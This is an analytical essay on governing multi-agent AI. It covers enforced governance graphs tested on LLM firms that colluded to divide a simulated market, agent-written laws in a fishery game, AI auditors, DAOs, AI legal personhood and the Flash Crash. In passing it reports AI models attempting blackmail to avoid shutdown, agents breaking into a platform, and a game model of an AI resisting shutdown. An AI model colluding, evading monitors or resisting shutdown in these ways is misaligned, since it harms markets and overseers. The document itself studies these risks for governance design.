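In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis applied this work to software. They considered open systems in which nobody is in overall control, agents compete for scarce resources, and some agents break the rules by accident or on purpose. They argued that in such systems, a lasting way to distribute resources matters more than the best possible distribution. They treated this as a problem of managing a commons and expressed Ostrom's principles in formal logic, which a computer can apply. For instance, the fifth principle could become a rule that an agent loses one turn the first time it takes too much and its membership the third time.

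Ostrom's principles may not transfer completely. *Governance by Design* (2026) notes that the communities she studied had stable shared values, so her principles do not explain how to create or maintain them. Agents from different companies may have no values in common. In a fishing village, largely the same people make the rules, follow them and go hungry if the fish run out. In the insulin case, the agents would use the shared stock, but the person who ends up in hospital when the rules fail would not be a member of the institution. Giving every agent a vote would formally satisfy the third principle but still leave that person without a say.

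### How a governance graph works

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote their paper as a test of a design that Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. The design is a governance graph, which is a map of the standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. It works as follows:

1. The designers choose the permitted states, such as active, warned, fined and suspended. An agent's state determines which actions are open to it.
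2. They decide which transitions between states are possible and what triggers each one. A trigger has to be observable, like a pattern of prices or an entry in a message log. All of this goes into a public file called the manifest.
3. A monitoring program, the Oracle, compares the agents' behaviour with the manifest. If it detects a probable breach, it opens a case and attaches the evidence.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest allows the transition and then imposes the sanction. It records each step in a log that nobody can rewrite.
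5. The agent can return to good standing when a sanction expires, or earn its way back through a period of compliance.

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish such rules from ordinary instructions using a grammar that Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford. In this grammar, a norm states who must do what and when, and a rule adds an "or else", which is a penalty for not complying. A prompt that tells an agent not to collude is only a norm, which the agent may ignore if it benefits from doing so.

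The threatened sanction therefore has to be large enough that a breach does not pay. Suppose collusion earns a firm an extra profit of *G* per round, the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction is *p*, and the sanction costs the firm *S*. Collusion does not pay if *p* × *S* is at least *G*. If the extra profit is $1,000 and the chance of a sanction is 40%, the sanction has to cost at least $2,500. This works even on an agent that cares only about profit, so the designers do not need to know what the agent values.

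Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a graph is much easier to check than the agents themselves. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact badly, while the graph stays the same however many agents join. This seems too optimistic, because the gain from collusion and the chance of detecting it both depend on which agents are in the market. A fine that deters two firms may not deter ten, so someone would have to recheck whether the fine still works as the population changed.

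The design also assumes that agents are tempted to misbehave, but neither agent in the insulin case was. A graph could still have helped if it had included a trigger such as "this town has had no insulin for one day" and a state in which the ordering agent may not reduce its orders. But somebody would have had to think of that trigger beforehand and persuade three firms to share the data it needs.

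### The Cournot experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a governance graph in a simulated Cournot market with two firms and two products. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The two firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. Language models had already done this in a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues.

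A language model ran each firm, with the aim of maximising profit. It could see the previous 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and it kept notes on its plans. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model facing a copy of itself and each of the other two. This made six set-ups, and each ran 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition:

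- With no governance, the firms simply pursued profit.
- With written rules, each firm's prompt contained a fixed prohibition on collusion and market division, which nobody enforced.
- With enforced rules, a governance graph issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. In every round the firms also received a notice of their standing and advice on how to recover it.

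The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each run with what would happen if both firms chose their quantities independently. The rating depended on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product.

| Outcome | No governance | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
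| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Severe collusion fell from 45 of 90 runs to 5. Enforcement reduced the average rating in all six set-ups. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

The firms still often broke the rules under the graph, but the penalties kept their behaviour within limits. The graph issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

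The size of the effect is uncertain because the Oracle penalised specialisation and dominance, which are also what the rating measures. If both firms had instead cut their output of both products by the same amount, prices would have risen, but the rating would have stayed low. The drop in profits suggests competition did increase, although the fines may account for part of the drop. Firms in the enforced condition also got regular advice that the others did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of the advice.

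Written rules sometimes work without enforcement. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to decide whether to pass a confidential file to another organisation. There were no violations in 384 episodes under a detailed written rule, the same result as under the best enforced rule. Enforcement may matter most when breaking the rule is very profitable, as it was in the Cournot market.

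*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) also supports building controls into the system. In its simulations of groups of up to 100 agents, software looked for harmful patterns and adjusted the agents' goals or policies in response. This prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested. So there is fairly good evidence that machines can enforce a rule once somebody has defined the harm in a way software can measure.

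### AI systems that check other AI systems

A graph with fixed triggers will miss whatever its designers did not foresee. Another approach is to have AI systems with more judgement do the checking. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the usual way of correcting AI, in which people rate a model's answers, resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. Human societies don't depend on everyone being virtuous because they have institutions such as courts, where the roles of judge, lawyer and juror stay the same whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues think agents need equivalent institutions.

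For government, they propose AI systems with distinct values, such as fairness or due process, to check other AI systems. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. A court's AI could examine whether an executive agency's automated risk assessments are constitutional. They suggest that the alternative is a financial regulator sending business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI traders. They compare their proposal to the US Constitution, in which each branch of government restrains the others, and say humans would remain in the loop.

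This is a good argument for giving regulators powerful AI, but a weaker one for thinking that AI systems could reliably check one another without people. The branches of the American government have different members, who gain and lose their positions in different ways, whereas two AI auditors may be copies of the same model. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents that seem independent can share training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be poor evidence that either is right. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's assessment before it sees the others'. That would help with shared errors, but someone still has to decide what the labour department's AI counts as discrimination, and Evans and colleagues leave that to governments.

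Checks between agents can also be much simpler than this. According to Cranefield and Oren, an agent that gives accounts to other agents and demands accounts from them would have to know when it owes an explanation, keep the relevant information, and be able to change its plans afterwards. In the insulin case, the allocation agent could have asked the ordering agent why the town's order had shrunk. If the answer was "because a van was late", the allocation agent would have had no reason to infer that demand had fallen, and the loop might have stopped in its first round. No human inspector could question every order like this. Such an exchange would prevent harm, but it would not give the patient an explanation or any money.

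### Agents that write their own laws

Researchers wrote the rules for the Cournot agents. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write the rules themselves. Five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and starved if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings.

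In the governed condition, agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority took effect automatically. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member. In each condition, eight language models played five games each, making 40 runs.

In the easiest version, the lake held 100 units of fish. The agents could take 50 without reducing the stock and needed only 35. Without laws, 52.5% of the groups completed all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 75% with laws. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In a harder version, where there was just enough fish on average, the rate was 5% with or without laws. In the hardest version, the lake held 56 units, so the sustainable catch was 28, enough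 for four agents but not five. None of the groups without laws succeeded, and only one of the 40 with laws did.

Agents in trouble often proposed to expel someone and then voted the proposal down. To find out why, Rehm varied what voters saw of a single law. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the ballot named an agent to be removed immediately, but 54.7% of the time when the ballot named nobody and the removal would come later. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so not knowing about it does not explain the difference.

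The way the ballot presents a law can thus matter more than what the law does, which gives whoever designs the ballot a great deal of influence. Rehm designed the ballot in this experiment, and also decided which parts of the world a law could change and what counted as success. Two changes to the hardest version each raised the success rate to 27.5%. One allowed the agents to reason at greater length, and all 11 of its successful groups succeeded by expelling members. The other gave the group a reserve of 100 units, and ten of its 11 successful groups kept all five members. The two results are identical by the official measure, even though the difference would matter to the owner of an expelled agent.

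### Who writes the rules, who changes them and who hears an appeal

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules, which Törnberg applies to AI agents. Operational rules govern everyday actions, such as how much fish an agent may catch. Collective-choice rules determine how the group makes and changes operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who has the authority to set up those procedures.

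In the Cournot experiment, people controlled all three levels. The researchers chose the fines, adjusted them in pilot runs and then locked them. In the fishery, the agents controlled the operational rules, but Rehm had already decided that a simple majority could pass a law and that no law could change that rule. Neither experiment shows agents governing themselves at the constitutional level.

Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose in *AgentCity* that agents pass laws, ordinary software execute them, and humans judge disputes. The laws would be smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out their own terms. Humans would also write base rules that no agent could change. Every agent would have a human owner on record, who would receive its rewards and penalties. Ruan and Zhang work for a blockchain foundation, and Rehm notes that they report no completed evaluation of the design.

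They expect that if each agent is aligned with its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will behave as people want. The insulin case is a counterexample, because both agents were following reasonable instructions. The humans in Ruan and Zhang's design are also mainly the system's founders and the owners of its agents. A patient who owns no agent would need some other way to complain.

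Appeals are the least developed part of these proposals. The governance graph gives a fined agent a way back to good standing, but no way to argue that the original finding was wrong. Suppose two firms specialise, one in coffee and the other in tea, because each can grow its crop cheaply. A program that checks only quantities and market shares might flag this as collusion. The firms could escape the fines by changing their production, but they could not argue that their specialisation was legitimate.

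Törnberg calls for independent appeals, along with records of each decision and the reasons for it. Those appeals have to reach a person or organisation that can bear the consequences. An operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent whose reputation is damaged, so Törnberg holds identifiable human or organisational operators accountable. Törnberg applies this approach in MoltJournal, an experimental scientific journal he runs for AI agents. Its rules are public and machine-readable, and each contribution has a lasting operator and a record of the model that produced it.

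### The DAO and Ooki DAO

People have tried to replace human institutions with code. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. Members usually hold tokens that let them vote on proposals, and the code carries out the result. These members have mostly been people rather than AI agents, but DAOs are still a useful test of whether rules enforced by code can work without courts and officials.

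The DAO, an investment fund launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Its terms gave the fund's code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, out of the fund. The code had executed as written, so if it was the only law that applied, investors arguably had no grounds for complaint.

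Most people in the Ethereum community did not accept this. A delay in the code kept the taker from spending the money for several weeks, while developers, investors and the operators of the network's computers argued about what to do. In July, most of the operators adopted new software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and kept running the original record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

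The investors had in effect won an appeal, but no rule had said who would hear it or by what standard. This mattered in November 2017, when a user accidentally locked more than 500,000 ether in wallets that relied on a shared piece of code. The owners asked for a similar rescue, and the community did not agree to one. There were reasons to treat the cases differently, since nobody had stolen the locked funds and a second intervention would have made such rescues a habit. But no body was required to hear the owners and give them a reasoned answer.

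The second test concerns outsiders. The company bZeroX ran a platform for leveraged bets on digital currencies. In 2021 its founders transferred control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, and according to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) they told the community that this would protect the platform from regulators. The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trading. The DAO had no office where the CFTC could send the papers, so the CFTC delivered them through the website's help chat and a post on the DAO's discussion forum. A federal judge in California accepted this and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a legal category for groups that act together without forming a company.

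In June 2023 a judge entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO after nobody appeared in court to defend it. The judge ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The judgment is a weak precedent because no defendant contested the CFTC's claims, but it shows that a court may reject code as a defense and look for the people behind it.

The case also shows that, in Bovens's terms, a forum can impose consequences without any actor explaining its conduct or answering questions. The founders and their company had settled with the CFTC for $250,000, but it was far from clear which token holders should pay the DAO's own penalty. If AI agents had cast the votes, the court would have needed another step to reach a person.

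### Machine enforcement under human rules

Defenders of machine institutions can reply that these arguments support dividing the labour between people and machines. People would decide what the institution is for and what risks are acceptable, and they would hear appeals. Machines would monitor every transaction, apply the rules and keep the records. Törnberg takes roughly this position, as do Evans and colleagues. Engin and colleagues require something similar when they ask for continuous monitoring by a body with the power to correct what it finds.

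This moderate claim is convincing, and the experiments, though limited, support it. The complaint that human institutions are slow does not apply, because a person does not have to approve each action. Most of the objections about legitimacy do not apply either, provided that the people who write the rules are accountable to those the rules affect. If the three firms wrote the manifest by themselves, the town would have no say in it, however well it was enforced.

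The division is hard to maintain because many technical settings are policy decisions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues deliberately set their Oracle to avoid false accusations, even though it would then miss some collusion in the early rounds. That may be sensible for a market, but with insulin, most people would probably prefer false alarms to missed shortages. An engineer who sets the threshold makes that choice for them, so a human institution should at least approve the numbers.

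The number of decisions also makes human review difficult. The graph in the Cournot experiment issued more than 700 warnings and fines in 90 small markets with two firms each, and no tribunal could review decisions at that rate across a whole economy. Human judges would have to concentrate on serious sanctions and on patterns in the minor ones, and the software would need to favor penalties that a successful appeal can undo. The Cournot graph limited the use of suspension, blocking 244 requests because the evidence had not persisted for long enough. With essential goods, the choice of sanction also affects other people, since suspending the wholesaler's agent without a replacement could leave every town in the region short.

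Full self-government is a different claim. It would mean that agents write the constitutional rules, choose the judges and decide whose complaints count. None of the experiments tested this. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, comes closer than most by proposing a "Judicial DAO" to settle disputes between agents, but concedes that it needs more theoretical work to show when participants would accept its rulings. Better models might well solve the technical problems. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, allow that AI may one day design and run agent institutions by itself, but think humans should have a say in the values of those institutions for as long as humans bear the consequences. This is a better reason for human involvement than any current weakness of the technology, because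 it would apply even to agents that governed well.

In the town's case, the moderate version might have a medicines regulator rule that no pharmacy may go more than one day without insulin, and require the three firms to share their stock and delivery data with a monitoring program. When the town's pharmacy runs out, the program would stop the ordering agent from making further cuts, reserve stock at the wholesaler and alert the carrier's planner. The wholesaler could appeal if it thought another town needed the stock more. A patient could ask why the limit is one day and not twelve hours, and the regulator would have to answer.

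## The view that AI systems should answer for themselves as legal persons

At present, the wholesaler's allocation agent could explain the shortage to a regulator, but it could not compensate the patient or suffer a lasting penalty. Some writers propose changing the law so that an AI system could hold money, make contracts, appear in court under its own name and lose its assets if it caused harm.

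### A bundle of duties and powers

A legal person has its own rights and duties but need not be human. Companies are legal persons, and so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which gained the status in 2017 in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. That year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating "electronic persons", robots that would be liable for the damage they caused. The Commission's expert advisers recommended against this in 2019, and Idaho and Utah have since passed laws forbidding AI personhood.

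*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes the proposal without claiming that AI systems are conscious. It defines personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the person and some owed to the person. A society can separate these obligations, much as the law may let someone farm a field but not sell it. An AI system might therefore sign contracts and pay damages without having a vote. But it must be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences.

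For the allocation agent, the bundle could include duties to keep records and compensate patients, and the power to hold money to pay that compensation. This goes further than attribution, which gives the agent no legal standing.

### Ships and companies

Leibo and colleagues take their main analogy from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A claimant can therefore sue the ship itself, and a court can seize it and sell it if the owner doesn't pay. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. But a ship is valuable, can't be copied and eventually has to enter a port, whereas a copy of an agent may be worth nothing to a buyer. Leibo and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing that courts seize the agent's registration, without which it could not lawfully do business.

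Companies may be a closer precedent, because they own property, make contracts and go to court even though they have no minds. Software might already be able to run one. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2016 that American rules for forming a limited liability company do not explicitly require a human. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) suggests that AI systems could use corporate structures if necessary, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that already bind companies.

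In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) develop the idea into the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other agents. The law would recognise a contract or payment as the A-corp's act only if it carried the certificate. The A-corp would pay for its wrongs out of its own assets, and the owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

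Arbel and colleagues think that holding only owners liable is not enough, because nobody can watch every decision an AI agent makes. They argue that if a Walmart employee killed several people, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Walmart, since the employee could have prevented the crime most easily.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a more ambitious case about future AI systems that are at least as capable as people, plan strategically and pursue goals that people do not want. Under present law such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would have good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game, with illustrative payoffs, in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Shutting the system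 down counts as an attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI system with punishment makes no difference, because it already expects people to shut it down.

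Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. People and AI systems could then trade to their mutual benefit. If the value of future trade raised the payoff from peace above 5,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so the law could fine it for a small breach and exclude it from a market for a serious one. Lawmakers could make its rights conditional on duties, such as disclosing how it uses its computing power and not improving its own abilities without human oversight.

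Peace isn't guaranteed even then, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept this and think the law could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They also acknowledge that property might help an AI system become powerful enough to win a conflict with few losses, after which no legal penalty would deter it. They still expect rights to reduce the danger more often than they increase it. But that conclusion relies on the model's assumption that conflict is practically certain without rights. If developers can go on replacing old models without a fight, rights would add a risk and remove very little. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that people can no longer reliably control.

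### Agents without owners

The hardest case for existing law is an agent with no identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim may find nobody to sue. An heir may have inherited the agent without knowing it exists.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI agents to animals under medieval English law. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, that law treated most domesticated dogs as safe and regulated dangerous ones through their owners. People tolerated foxes but hunted wolves, because wolves were dangerous and nobody could control them. Their framework sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

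| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which told business owners they could take a cut of workers' tips | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

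In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock describes two ways agents can end up without an owner. They may delegate to one another through thousands of layers, until nobody can trace the result to a person. Or someone may set an agent running and forget about it, which makes it more like a stray dog.

The framework treats control and accountability as one thing, but either can exist without the other. Harvard Magazine describes the OpenAI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, discussed in a later section, as a version of the wolf scenario. Those agents were out of control, but they had a known developer. An anonymous user, meanwhile, may have full control of an agent that nobody can trace. The framework also classifies agents one at a time. Both agents in the insulin case have known owners, so they would be Pomeranians or pit bulls,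 but the harm came from the loop between them.

Weinstock's first remedy, which does not require personhood, is for agents to carry digital dog tags that identify their owners. A bank could then block any agent without one from its website. This fits modern law, which, as *Law-Following AI* observes, directs its commands at human beings even when it protects animals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which nobody could register an agent whose ownership was unclear. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired, and every system that checked credentials would then refuse it.

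Leibo and colleagues doubt that such rules are enough, because owners die or hide and an ownerless agent may be doing useful work. Cutting off an agent that businesses rely on to settle disputes, for example, could hurt those businesses. Weinstock suggests holding truly untraceable agents legally liable as corporations are, which might give the agents a reason to take part in the legal system.

However, a court could appoint an administrator for a useful agent, as it does for an insolvent company. An agent that hides from a register of owners would probably hide from a register of persons too. Personhood would therefore help mainly with ownerless agents whose assets a court can reach, and even then the court may not need it. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against cars and sums of money, which are not legal persons.

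### Shields, empty accounts and copies

A common objection is that the people behind an AI system would use its personhood to escape liability. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) attributes this warning to Joanna Bryson and colleagues (2017). A precedent is the International Tin Council, which governments created as a separate legal body to support the price of tin. After it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member states, but Britain's highest court held that the states did not owe its debts.

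If the wholesaler set up its allocation agent as a legal person with €50,000, the patient might win a judgment for €300,000 but collect only €50,000 and bear the other €250,000. The wholesaler would keep whatever the agent had saved it. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls this kind of personhood an "opaque" legal fiction. It prefers a "permeable" one, which would trace liability back to the people whose choices the system carries out.

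Supporters reply that the law can require AI agents to have money to pay claims. Leibo and colleagues draw on the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that an owner could give a slave to do business with, which limited the owner's liability to the fund's value. A "digital peculium" would be capital or insurance that an agent must have before it may operate. If the allocation agent had to carry €1 million of cover, a patient with a valid claim could collect in full.

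Compulsory insurance is a good answer to the problem of empty accounts, but it doesn't depend on legal personhood. Many countries require drivers to insure their cars without making the cars legal persons, and a legislature could require the wholesaler to insure its agent in the same way. The patient would also still need a rule that made the agent liable, because dividing stock according to recent orders is no more wrongful when an agent with legal personhood does it than when a wholesaler does.

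Copying also makes it harder to hold an AI agent responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve the internet connection and enlists several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one named in the log. Before punishing the agent responsible, a court would have to decide how many agents there were. Leibo and colleagues add that a penalised agent could return as a copy with new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can start a new one without the old debts.

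With an A-corp, no one has to decide which copies are the same agent, because the penalty falls on a pool of assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems managing the pool to protect it by giving authority only to agents that share their goals. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. The argument is plausible but assumes that the AI managers can tell which agents share their goals.

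An agent could also do damage without using the certificate. Arbel and colleagues therefore want governments to require A-corps where agents need something that regulators can withhold, such as computing power or access to American markets.

### The desire for someone to blame

Even if an AI system were a legal person with good insurance, its victims might still want someone to punish. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. Machines will cause more harm as they act more independently, but they probably lack the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor took a reckless risk. Strict liability and insurance can compensate victims without identifying a culprit. Making a company pay may not satisfy people either.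 Danaher gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their banks.

People might be content to punish the machine. Danaher compares this to the hotel owner in the comedy *Fawlty Towers* who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. The danger is that manufacturers would design machines to attract blame that the manufacturers deserved.

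Lima and colleagues tested these attitudes on 3,315 Americans, who read about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Yet respondents tended to doubt that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution, and they opposed letting machines own assets that could be used to pay damages. They were more willing to believe that a machine could learn from its mistakes. The study predates today's agents, so opinions may have changed, but it suggests that personhood would not easily satisfy the demand for punishment.

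*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether retributive intuitions should have authority. If nobody in the insulin case did wrong, the family's wish for a culprit is understandable, but it is not a good reason to create one. The wish does give a regulator a reason to explain publicly why it is punishing nobody, since people may otherwise blame the carrier's planner.

### Whether a fine changes an agent's conduct

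If a court took €100,000 from an account in the allocation agent's name, nothing in the agent's instructions would lead it to behave differently. The fine would have an effect only if a manager at the wholesaler noticed the loss and changed those instructions. Legal personhood for an agent like this would only add a step before the penalty reaches the wholesaler.

Agents that are trying to maximise profit do respond to fines, because a fine reduces their profit. In the Cournot experiment, such agents colluded far less once a governance graph imposed penalties, though the advice they also received may have helped. None of them was a legal person, so an agent does not need that status to respond to a penalty.

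The effect of fining an AI agent may not last beyond the task, because an agent that keeps no memory of the fine cannot learn from it unless its developer retrains it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that designers can penalise an agent by lowering its reward while it is still learning. For agents built on language models, it suggests restrictions such as removing tools, shared memory or communication channels. Such restrictions protect other people whether or not the agent cares about being restricted.

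An agent that cares about penalties may try to avoid them dishonestly. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Giving an agent property to protect could make it more careful or better at hiding what it has done. The outcome depends partly on how likely the agent is to be caught, as it does with companies.

A fine changes an agent's own conduct only if the loss matters to its goal and the agent can anticipate or remember it. Otherwise the fine works by influencing the owner, if there is one. This supports direct sanctions for long-running agents that manage their own budgets, but it is a weak reason to grant legal personhood to every AI shopping assistant.

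### The human institutions behind an AI person

Legal personhood would give human institutions another defendant, but each version of the proposal would still depend on those institutions. Leibo and colleagues rely on registrars to issue credentials and on courts to order seizures. An A-corp needs a registry that records its human owners and a law that defines what its certificate authorises. Salib and Goldstein stress that the rights they propose will not appear by themselves, because judges are unlikely to enforce an AI system's contracts while the written law treats it as property. Human institutions would also have to decide how much capital an agent must hold and who may claim it.

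For that to change, agents would need a way to enforce judgments against one another without human help. Leibo and colleagues describe part of such a system. Medieval courts could declare someone an outlaw, which withdrew the law's protection and left the punishment to private people. In the same way, registered agents could refuse to deal with any agent that had lost its registration. But a government can still freeze an agent's bank account, and a cloud company can switch off its server. Agents would have to control the money and computers they depend on, keep their own records of identity and ownership, and choose judges whose rulings no human official could overturn.

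Human institutions would then no longer be needed to hold an agent to account. The patient would still need the right to bring a claim before the agents' court, and some assurance that the court would give a human's interests due weight. The agents would also have to be unable to withdraw that right at will.

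## Whether human bodies can govern systems that act faster than people

Some computer scientists want machines to govern one another, partly because human institutions are slow. A trading program can send thousands of orders while a supervisor reads one, and a court may take years to decide who was at fault. If governing an action means watching it and being able to stop it, people cannot govern systems this fast. Securities trading, aviation and pricing have used automated systems for years, and official records describe what people did when those systems caused harm.

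### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, though the index recovered much of its loss before the close.

Two US regulators investigated together: the CFTC, which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), describes programs belonging to many firms reacting to one another. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. In a passage that Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the investigators explain that the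 firm's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. A loop then developed:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts.
2. They did not want to keep them, so they resold them, largely to one another.
3. This raised the trading volume, although few new buyers had arrived.
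4. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell about 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, it tries to sell about 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds at the worst of the crash, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200. It also reports that buy orders had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The wholesaler's agent in the insulin case misread smaller orders in much the same way.

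At 2:45:28 p.m., another program stopped the fall by pausing the market for five seconds. It was run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-Minis trade. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. No official could have ordered the pause in time, but people at the exchange had decided in advance when the software should impose one.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a single cent. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. A standing rule allowed them to cancel clearly erroneous trades. Quoine, the cryptocurrency exchange in the Singapore case, had by contrast told its users that completed trades were irreversible. But the American exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the crash, and someone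 who had sold at 59% below the earlier price had to accept the loss.

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the investigators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September. They did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Selling a large number of contracts quickly was not an offence. CME disputed the emphasis on this one sale, which made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market, partly by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. They said his manipulation had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed is still disputed, and nobody has been held accountable for the crash as a whole.

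### Price bands and a shared record

Regulators responded with more automatic limits on trading. Since 2013 each American share has had a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day, so a share that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95 or above $105. If the share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes on every exchange. Separate rules halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, unless it is almost closing time. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

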